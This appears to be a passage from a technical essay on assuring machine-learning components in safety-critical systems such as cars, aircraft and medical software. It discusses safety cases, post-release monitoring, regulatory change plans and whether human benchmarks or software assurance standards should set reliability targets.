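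Restricting the format of a model's output makes the model easier to test and check. At each step, the surrounding program can give a probability of zero to every token that would break the required format, then choose among the rest. This can limit the output to one of three warning colours, for example, or to a dose between 0 and 10 milligrams. Developers can then measure the sensitivity and specificity of a red warning as they would for any other diagnostic test. But output in the correct format can still be wrong, such as a dose of 5 milligrams for a patient who needs 0.5.

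An independent check can catch some of those errors. For example, a conventional program could reject any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. Simple rules can be very effective in the situations they cover. Penda initially built decision trees for common conditions into its records system. Together with other improvements, they raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year. But the rules covered too few situations to help with most of a clinician's work, so Penda turned to a language model.

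Asking a model to check its own answer is a much weaker safeguard. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which models changed correct answers to wrong ones when asked to reconsider them. A second model from another company isn't fully independent either, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

Finally, developers can limit the model to giving advice. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. When the model only advises, harm requires both a bad suggestion and a person who accepts it. These events are unlikely to be independent, because the most dangerous suggestions are wrong but plausible. People can also err by ignoring correct advice, as clinicians often did with the first version of Penda's tool, which they used in only about 60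 per cent of visits.

The same restriction appears in aviation. One finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026 was an AI system that helps airline crews compare options during a flight. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the pilot remains the decision-maker. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

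### EASA on AI tools and generative models

Aviation organizations often use language models in tools on the ground, such as assistants for mechanics or certification engineers. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says a tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already applies a similar principle to conventional software development tools.

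If a language model drafts tests for flight software and an engineer checks every test against the requirements, the model's mistakes waste time but shouldn't reach the aircraft. If the engineer checks only one test in twenty, the organization is relying on the model for the rest. Checking is harder when the tool searches for problems. An engineer can verify every fault that a model finds in 10,000 maintenance reports, but would have to read the reports to find the ones it missed. Such a tool would need qualification unless someone repeated its work.

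EASA states this as a principle but has not yet written detailed rules for it. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists AI-based tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027. Outside aviation, the draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems.

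EASA's guidance on generative models, which include language models, is at an even earlier stage. Its regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, leaves these models for a later extension. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses.

According to a summary on a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft concept paper of June 2026 goes further and includes language models in its scope. It would allow off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on how critical their function may be and careful evaluation of their performance. A system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An advisory tool with evidence like Penda's might benefit from such a rule if its developer could show that it improves safety,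 not only the written record.

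## Safety cases and keeping them valid after release

A safety case is the argument that connects test results, proofs, process records and monitor data to the question of whether a component is safe enough to use, which none of them can settle alone. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, follow a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UN's new driving rules require a safety case for every automated driving system. The argument also has to hold after release, when the roads, the patients and often the component itself change.

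### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker adds a camera-based pedestrian detector to an automatic emergency brake for country roads. The driver stays in control, and the brake acts only when a collision is close. The top claim is that the detector's errors create no unacceptable risk in dry weather, by day, at up to 70 kilometres per hour. Engineers cannot measure that directly, so they break it into smaller claims and write down what could defeat each one:

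| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits on errors are strict enough | Hazard analysis, and a comparison with how often attentive drivers notice pedestrians too late | The drivers in the comparison were tired or distracted |
| The data cover the operating domain | Records of how developers specified, collected and checked the images | Nobody thought of people pushing prams |
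| The trained detector stays within the limits | Error rates on independent test images, for each type of pedestrian | Training and test images share a flaw |
| The monitor rejects unfamiliar objects but accepts pedestrians | Tests of the detector and monitor together | The monitor also rejects people in unusual clothes |
| The detector works in the car as it did in testing | Tests on the car's own computer and on a track | The production camera differs from the test camera |
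| Conditions stay as the developers assumed | Counts of errors and unusual inputs after release | Nobody notices the errors |

The human comparison supports only the first claim. It can justify a limit of, say, one late detection per 100,000 miles, but it cannot show that the detector meets that limit. Process records show what the engineers did, but a well-documented detector may still miss people. Test statistics apply only to conditions like those in the test. A monitor can catch some errors, but it does not show how many are tolerable.

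No single piece of this evidence is enough to support the top claim. All of it together is enough only if the six claims cover everything important that could go wrong. The table omits, for example, the risk that a driver who trusts the brake will watch the road less.

### The York method, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case, has six stages, each ending with a template argument that the developer fills in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a monitor rejects images unlike the training data.

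In stage 1, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, taking into account any person or conventional part that could catch its errors. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. It might miss a pedestrian, though the driver could still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which can kill and which the driver cannot counteract.

In stage 2, engineers turn these requirements into measurable ones. SMIRK may miss pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7 per cent of images and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. Hawkins and colleagues write that criteria for acceptable risk can come from an existing system, from standards, or from experts and users. In their example of cancer screening, the error limits take account of what human experts achieve. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's main accuracy target,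 93 per cent, from an illustrative example in the York guidance and then checked it in their own tests. Taking the target from an example is reasonable for a demonstration but would be a serious weakness in a real car's safety case.

Stage 3 covers the data, with much the same checks as in EASA's learning assurance. SMIRK's images came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures. The developers trained the network on three figures and ran their own tests on two more. They reserved the other three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for the final verification.

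The developers train and test the model in stage 4. In stage 5, they verify it on data that had no influence on training. Engineers from a separate company did this for SMIRK, with these results:

| | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

In stage 6, engineers install the component and test the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of the 13 encounters with cones, cubes and other shapes.

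The monitor brought false detections within the limit but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues treated the child as the hardest case and found that the limits still held. But in their counts for each figure, the construction worker accounted for 92 per cent of the additional misses, all of which occurred within 50 metres. If each figure appears in about a third of the close-range images, SMIRK missed the worker in about 8.5 per cent of those showing him, which is over the limit. The monitor may have rejected him because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

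The design makes such an error worse because SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly in later images once the monitor has rejected it. None of the four listed system tests with the worker ended in a collision, but four tests are too few to dismiss the problem.

### UL 4600

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its template argument includes the explicit assumption that engineers have set the right requirements for the system around it. UL 4600, the US standard published as UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), covers the whole vehicle. It requires a safety case built from claims and gives engineers long lists of points to consider. The third edition extended it to trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

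Under the scope statement of ANSI/UL 4600, reproduced by GlobalSpec, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to the lists of prompts. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what the case looks like. The standard also sets no pass mark and no benchmark for road testing, according to The Robot Report. As under the UN rules, an assessor therefore has no fixed crash rate to judge a case against. The prompts still make it harder to overlook a known problem.

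### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Nancy Leveson made this criticism of safety cases in 2011. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe after decades of service. They missed the fire hazard that preparing the safety case should have revealed.

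The SMIRK paper gives two different limits for the same requirement. The requirement itself allows 1 per cent of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results table allows 3 per cent. Verification with the monitor switched on found that 2.3 per cent failed, and Borg and colleagues counted the requirement as met. One of the two limits may be a slip, but the discrepancy reached the published paper despite the project's formal inspections and independent testers.

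Several remedies are meant to make the search for objections part of the work. Engineers can list doubts, often called defeaters, and keep each one open until evidence resolves it or a named person accepts the remaining risk. In a stricter version called eliminative argumentation, confidence rises only when engineers remove a doubt, so another favourable test doesn't raise it unless the test resolves an open doubt. A company can also pay an independent team to write the case against release. Fixing every limit before testing prevents anyone from relaxing it to fit the results.

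Hardly anyone has measured whether these remedies change decisions, and a list of doubts can include only those somebody has thought of. Publishing safety cases probably helps outsiders find problems. The figures that show SMIRK's problems are all in Borg and colleagues' own tables, but manufacturers usually keep their safety cases confidential.

### Indicators and alarms after release

UL 4600 calls a safety-related measurement a safety performance indicator. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor. Leading indicators are useful because the events they track are more frequent and often harmless. The post warns that companies may label measurements unrelated to safety, such as ride smoothness, as safety indicators. Tying each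 indicator to a claim in the safety case avoids this, because engineers then know which part of the argument fails when the indicator passes its threshold.

Suppose the carmaker claims at most one late detection per 100,000 miles and wants to know quickly if the true rate is three. Its engineers should not repeat an ordinary significance test every day, because a detector exactly at the claimed rate would eventually fail one by chance. A sequential test allows them to check continuously. They calculate how much more probable the record would be at the higher rate than at the claimed one. After k late detections in x hundred thousand miles, the logarithm of that ratio is:

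score = k · ln 3 − 2x

Each late detection adds 1.1 to the score, and every 100,000 miles driven subtracts 2. The engineers raise an alarm when the record is 20 times as probable at the higher rate, which is a score of ln 20, or 3.0:

| Late detections | Alarm if they occur within |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 miles |
| 5 | 125,000 miles |
| 10 | 400,000 miles |
| 20 | 949,000 miles |

A detector at the claimed rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of setting off this alarm, however long the test runs. If the true rate has been three per 100,000 miles since the test began, the alarm comes after about 260,000 miles on average. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover that in just over five days.

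This test reacts slowly after a long good record. After 2 million miles at the claimed rate, the average score is −18. If the rate then tripled, the alarm would take another 1.6 million miles on average. Engineers can prevent this delay by never letting the score fall below zero, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). False alarms will then eventually occur, so engineers choose a threshold that makes them rare. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, a false alarm occurs about once in 160 million miles if the rate stays as claimed. If the rate triples, the alarm goes off within about 490,000 miles on average, or ten days for the same fleet. A rise of only 50 per cent is much harder to detect, because the score still tends to fall after such a rise.

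The count also has to include the worst errors, in which the detector never recognises a pedestrian at all. These are harder to find than late detections, because there is no later detection from which to trace back through the recording. The carmaker could search for occasions when the driver braked hard and the detector reported nothing, but that search would still overlook some misses.

Engineers can watch for changed conditions without waiting for errors. If the monitor rejected 1 per cent of images in testing, a random sample of 10,000 images from across the fleet should contain about 100 rejections, and chance alone would almost never produce 150. Such a rise is a reason to investigate, though the detector may handle the new conditions well. Errors can also increase while the inputs look normal.

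### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis prediction model used in US hospitals shows why developers' figures need checking in service. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies hospitals' electronic records systems, included a model in them that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for monitors) of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5.

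In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays that found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Differences in how the researchers and Epic defined sepsis may explain part of the gap. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for external tests of the first version from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the developer's best figure.

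Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That looks like an improvement, although the hospitals and methods differ from Michigan's. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. The researchers advise every hospital to validate the model locally, which hospitals often fail to do with such tools.

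### What a retrained model can inherit

When hospitals train locally, each runs a different model, so one hospital's results are weaker evidence about another's model. The same problem arises whenever a developer retrains a model, because the old test results, proofs and failure-free miles do not apply directly to the new weights.

Much of the safety case usually stays valid after a network is retrained, including the hazard analysis, the operating domain, the labelled images and any proof about the fallback that did not depend on the old weights. A monitor that uses the network's internal values needs new thresholds, however. A test set gradually becomes less independent if developers consult it for every release.

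Engineers can reuse recorded test data to check a new version of a component, even when the old version's results no longer apply. Suppose the old detector recognised the pedestrian in all of 300,000 independent recorded encounters, which by the rule of three supports a miss rate below one in 100,000. Engineers run the new version on the same recordings, and its output differs in 600 of them. They review those 600 and find no misses. The new version has then passed the same test, and this result supports the same limit, provided that nobody used the recordings to train it. Without the review, all 600 differences could be misses, a rate of one in 500.

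This works for a detector but much less well for software that drives. If the new version would have braked earlier, everything recorded after that moment shows a situation that would not have happened.

Developers can limit the harm from errors they have missed by releasing an update in stages. Suppose an update introduces a fault that injures one person per million miles, each car drives 100 miles a day, and the company needs two weeks to trace an injury to the software and withdraw the update. With 10,000 updated cars, about 14 more people would be injured in those two weeks. With 100 cars, the expected number is 0.14. But 100 cars drive only 300,000 miles in a month, which gives a 26 per cent chance of revealing the fault, so a cautious first stage will often end with the fault undiscovered. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technology where failures are tolerable,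 but not where the harm would be irreversible or serious for society.

### The FDA's change control plan

A US manufacturer generally must make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the agency can instead approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain for a device with AI, and the August 2025 version keeps all three.

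The *description of modifications* specifies each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. For an eye-screening program, one change might be retraining the network to accept images from a second camera. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand and deliver the update. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

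Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission. The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically, which EASA does not yet permit in aircraft. The changes must stay within the device's intended use (Healthcare Dive), and the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of them (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). If the manufacturer departs from the plan or wants a change outside it, it must make a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). So if the eye-screening program's new version failed its accuracy criterion, the manufacturer could not lower the criterion and release it anyway.

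The law also guards against gradual decline from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. A fixed minimum for accuracy would give the same protection across changes made under a single plan.

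With a plan, the FDA judges the manufacturer's method before the new model exists and does not review each result before release. This is reasonable when the changes are narrow and the criteria are strict. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. A hospital can start treating different patients or recording their data differently while the software stays the same. That can lower the model's accuracy, and the manufacturer will find out only if someone is measuring it.

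## The arguments for each standard, tested on cases

Safety cases and change plans need a reliability target, and engineers cannot derive one from test results. Choosing between a human benchmark and a software assurance standard is partly a moral decision.

### The case for a human benchmark

Supporters of a human benchmark argue that developers should release a learned component as soon as it does less harm than the person it replaces. They reason that what matters is how much harm people suffer, and that waiting leads to more deaths because the less safe person carries on in the meantime. In 2017, a German government commission made "a positive balance of risks" a condition for licensing automated cars, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

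When a learned component replaces a person, other equipment usually changes too. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10 per cent fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, entirely because the new cars have automatic emergency brakes and many old ones don't. In their example, switching on the computer driver makes each new car more dangerous. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11 per cent higher with it on than off. Defenders of the benchmark can answer by comparing the same model of car with and without the component. For a driverless taxi, they have to make the comparison with human-driven cars that have similar equipment.

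The claim that only total harm matters faces a harder objection. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that every car in the United States is automated and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child in a marked crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this outcome, and thinks they would have good reason to. In another example, passengers face no risk while pedestrians' risk triples. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522 (the 2022 figure) to about 22,600, but total deaths would still fall by more than 40 per cent.

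Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots. He keeps the human comparison, but only as one condition among several. A car must also not add substantial risk for any identifiable group, must obey traffic law except where a reasonable driver would not, and must have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall. A car that fails any one condition is unacceptable, however well it does on the others.

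A defender of the benchmark can reply that banning the cars in the crosswalk example would kill 30,000 more people a year, some of them children. Koopman's best answer is that such a specific pattern points to a fault engineers could repair, so the choice is seldom between these cars and no automated cars. That is convincing when the repair is quick. If it takes years, more people will die under his conditions, and he accepts that meeting them may at first save somewhat fewer people. He also spends much of his essay predicting what the public will tolerate, which is different from what it ought to tolerate.

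### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known support for the premise about waiting is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. They compared a policy of releasing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the comparison. The user supplies every input, including how fast travel grows, how fast people adopt automated cars, how safe those cars are at first and later, whether older ones can receive upgrades, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model calculates road deaths each year with and without automated cars.

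Kalra and Groves examined 500 combinations of assumptions. Over 15 years, releasing the cars at 10 per cent saved more lives in nearly all of them, as they write in a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years it did so in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two scenarios in detail:

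| | Release at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Suppose, as a simplification, that US road deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year and that adoption and safety both rise linearly. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 400,000, which is close to RAND's ratio. Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 are saved before 2035. The rest are saved later, because adoption takes decades and early release starts it sooner, so the comparison depends heavily on the length of the wait. If nearly perfect cars had gone on sale in 2025 and spread as quickly as in RAND's second scenario, waiting would have saved slightly more lives than early release.

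The same calculation creates a problem for supporters of the human benchmark. Suppose the cars released in 2020 were 10 per cent *more* dangerous than human drivers but became nearly perfect by 2035. They would still save about 770,000 lives, because hardly anyone would own one while they were more dangerous. So the deaths caused by waiting are also a reason to release cars that fail the benchmark. To rule this out, supporters need another premise, for example that nobody may put today's road users at greater risk to benefit future ones.

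Events have also differed from the scenarios. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and Waymo achieved its low injury-crash rate with a limited taxi service. That suggests a developer can far exceed a 10 per cent safety improvement before selling cars to the public, at least in cities it has mapped. Kalra herself thought the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of an automated-vehicle company at the time, and says neither he nor the company influenced the report.

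### The case for software assurance

The argument for software assurance is that every copy of a program has the same faults, that engineers should remove known hazards whatever the average risk, and that many of the people exposed to the risk did not choose it. A developer should therefore look for faults before release, and look hardest where a fault could do the most harm.

A good crash record is weaker evidence of safety when many cars can share a fault. Suppose one fleet kills 100 people a year in unrelated crashes, while another has a 1 per cent chance each year of a shared fault that kills 10,000. Both have the same expected number of deaths, but the second has about a 90 per cent chance of causing no deaths in ten years. Koopman and Widen write that a faulty update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of cars at once.

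People share weaknesses too, such as tiredness and drinking, but crash statistics already include tired and drunk drivers, and they don't yet reflect a fault in last week's software update. The argument gives developers a strong reason to search for shared faults, but less reason to follow any particular standard, because nobody has measured how much the required checks reduce failure rates.

The duty to remove known hazards has support in law. Courts judge a particular act, not a person's average conduct over a lifetime. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". US vehicle recalls work similarly. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) mention the recall of a driving system whose programmers had let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The recall did not depend on whether the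 cars were safer than average overall.

Removing each known hazard does not guarantee a safe car. Koopman describes a city where every automated car drives like an average 18-year-old. Engineers might find no specific defect to fix, yet the roads could be more dangerous than before. Koopman and Widen point out that the car standard ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from unrelated hazards. A car with 1,000 hazards, each causing one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, would have one every 100,000 hours. Engineers need some overall limit to decide whether that is acceptable, and the human benchmark is one way to set it.

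Consent is the weakest of the three premises as an argument for assurance in particular. Pedestrians did not choose to share the road with human drivers either, and keeping a safer car off the road exposes them to a larger risk they did not choose. The objection from consent still holds when a person's own risk rises. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, accordingly recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. This is still a comparison, but made separately for each group. For example, Waymo's record is reassuring for pedestrians as a whole but not necessarily for those who use wheelchairs.

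### Whether software standards cost lives

Critics of the assurance approach say it would exclude systems that save lives. If a network prevented 90 of every 100 deaths, it would be hard to justify rejecting it on the grounds that nobody can trace its weights to written requirements.

Koopman and Widen reply that the main car standards let developers choose their technology but require them to analyse hazards and reduce the risks, including those from faults that earlier accidents revealed. They also compare the complaint that standards "stifle innovation" with the attitude of the man who built the Titan, a submersible that imploded in 2023. That comparison is unfair to a developer with good safety data. A better argument in the same paper is that US regulators have not required carmakers to follow ISO 26262, so the standard can hardly have kept life-saving cars off American roads.

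The charge is stronger in aviation, where EASA's 2024 concept paper excludes learned components from assurance levels A and B regardless of their test results. But conventional airliner software very rarely contributes to deaths, so replacing it with a network could prevent few deaths and might cause many. The charge is most serious where the present way of doing a task kills many people and a standard keeps out a proven improvement. Driving meets the first condition, and medical diagnosis often does.

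### Three principles from the railways

Conventional engineers also compare new systems with existing ones. The European railway standard EN 50126-1 contains principles for deciding what risk is acceptable, three of which are well known. CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50126-2* (2007) gives guidance on applying them.

British law requires railways to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The rail regulator, ORR, takes its test from the court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, under which an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better camera would cost an operator £3 million and prevent one death, which the operator values at £2 million. The operator should probably fit the camera, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. If the camera cost £200 million, the operator would not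 have to fit it. The test applies even to a system that is already far safer than its predecessor. ORR also expects operators to follow relevant good practice as a minimum, which is one way technical standards can affect the decision.

French railway engineers require a new system to be *at least as good overall as the existing one* (GAMAB, from the French). The European Commission reasoned similarly when it based the first common railway safety targets on countries' existing performance, to keep railways from becoming less safe. Because the requirement applies to the system overall, engineers can offset a higher risk in one place with a lower risk in another. Koopman's objection to averages therefore applies here too.

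The third principle, *minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM), derives a limit from natural death rates. Global Railway Review describes it as a limit on the risk to an individual. The usual calculation starts with the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, and takes their death rate as 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each system a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year. US roads kill about 12 people per 100,000 a year. If every car were automated and as safe as today's drivers, the death rate would be 12 times the limit. If the cars were 90 per cent safer, the rate would still be slightly above it.

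These principles can give different answers for the same system, and engineering alone cannot settle which to use. Hatch's *Risk acceptance criteria for railway* (2022) reports general agreement that a political process should set the criteria, based on society's values. The risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity, also depends on such choices. *Is it safe enough?* (2014), a railway safety conference paper, criticizes the matrix for leaving its users to decide on the values themselves.

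### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys suggest that the public wants automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a study that Koopman and Widen cite, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human driving to be equally tolerable, and about 100 times as safe to be broadly accepted. Waymo's cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would make them between five and six times as safe, if injuries are a fair guide. That would be safe enough to be as tolerable as human driving, but far short of the level needed for broad acceptance.

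The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most rejected the average driver as a standard for automated cars. They accepted the "careful and competent" driver of British law only once it was clear that this meant someone better than average. One group discussed requiring the cars to be better than the top 5 per cent of drivers, and a participant in another group wanted no human standard. Another participant thought automated cars deserved some of the leniency people show to human drivers. The workshops were exploratory and did not use a representative sample.

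Answers to such questions also depend on what people believe the drawbacks of a strict standard are. Someone who wants a car to be 100 times as safe may change their mind on learning that it will take 20 years, or may think the wait is worthwhile. When asked what evidence they trusted, the workshop participants did not choose between the two approaches. They had most confidence in independent certification and audits, and in data on real-world safety outcomes. They distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

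### Four cases

The human benchmark suits a driverless taxi well because a person would otherwise be driving. Waymo's cars easily meet it on injuries. But if it were the only standard, Waymo could have left its cars driving past stopped school buses, since that fault had no visible effect on the injury figures. A strict assurance standard that required a verified fallback would probably have kept the taxis off city streets, and their safety benefit would have been lost. It is more sensible to use the human benchmark to decide whether the service may run, and the ALARP principle to decide which known faults the company must repair.

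The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft were designed to replace a very large table of advice. Suppose that in 10,000 dangerous encounters, pilots looking out of the window would have 500 collisions, an aircraft with the table 10, and an aircraft with the network 50. Anyone using a human benchmark would approve the network, even though it would have five times as many collisions as the table. The table is a better benchmark, and engineers can compare the two directly by giving both the same inputs and simulating the encounters where their advice differs. Assurance methods also work unusually well here, because the network has only five inputs and engineers can prove some of its properties.

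**An alert added to a clinician's work.** A sepsis alert doesn't have to outperform clinicians, because it doesn't replace them. The useful comparison is between clinicians with the alert and clinicians without it. Suppose clinicians without the alert recognise 800 of 1,000 cases in time, and the alert flags 30 per cent of the cases they miss. If they act on every alert, they catch 860. But if they come to rely on the alert, recognise only 750 by themselves, and dismiss half of the correct alerts because so many others are false, they catch about 788. The alert can therefore help or harm, depending on how clinicians respond. Software checks are still needed for faults that a trial making this comparison could easily miss, such as an alert attached to the wrong patient.

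No person could decide whether to fire an airbag in the few hundredths of a second available, so almost any design would meet a human benchmark. When airbags were new, they could only be compared with having no airbag, and they passed that test by saving many lives. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes more than 290 US deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to the airbags themselves, and many of the victims were children. Manufacturers responded with less forceful airbags and sensors that detect small passengers, which removed most of the danger and kept the benefit. Koopman's demand that developers repair risk hot spots was therefore practical in this case.

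For a new function like this, engineers can also use an absolute limit. Suppose a network controls the airbag, a person spends 400 hours a year in the car, and one unwanted firing in 40 is fatal. If the airbag had the whole MEM allowance of one death per 100,000 people a year, the network could fire it wrongly at most once per million hours. In practice the limit would be stricter, because the car's other dangerous parts share the allowance.

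### Comparing a component with whatever it replaces

These cases suggest a general rule that a new component should be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. The taxi would be compared with a human driver, the aircraft software with the table, and the alert with the unaided clinician. This rule is close to the French railway principle, and it explains why a human benchmark seems reasonable for cars but much too low for flight software.

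The rule can be hard to apply because people may disagree about what the component replaces. A small drone may have no room for the collision-avoidance table, so the network would replace nothing. A driverless taxi may replace a private car or a bus. Suppose that over the same distance, a passenger's risk is 10 units in a private car, 2 in the taxi and 1 in a bus. If nine in ten passengers would otherwise have gone by car and the rest by bus, their average risk falls from 9.1 to 2. If nine in ten would have taken the bus and the rest a car, it rises slightly, from 1.9 to 2. Koopman wants regulators to count this effect. A transport authority can do so, but the engineers who certify the driving software cannot control who stops taking the bus.

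The rule can also be too lenient when the predecessor is poor. For example, a program that matched the eye doctors who scored worst against the retinopathy reference standard would miss two patients in three. Adding the ALARP principle would help, because the manufacturer would have to make any further improvement whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Where nothing existed before, as with the first airbags, the rule requires only that the component do more good than harm, which gives too little protection to the people the component harms.

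When a learned component replaces conventional software, meeting the rule still requires assurance. The developer of a network for a level A flight function would have to show that it is at least as safe as a program whose dangerous failures are too rare to measure in any practical test. The developer could not compare failure rates, so would have to rely on proofs, design checks and a fallback that works without the network.
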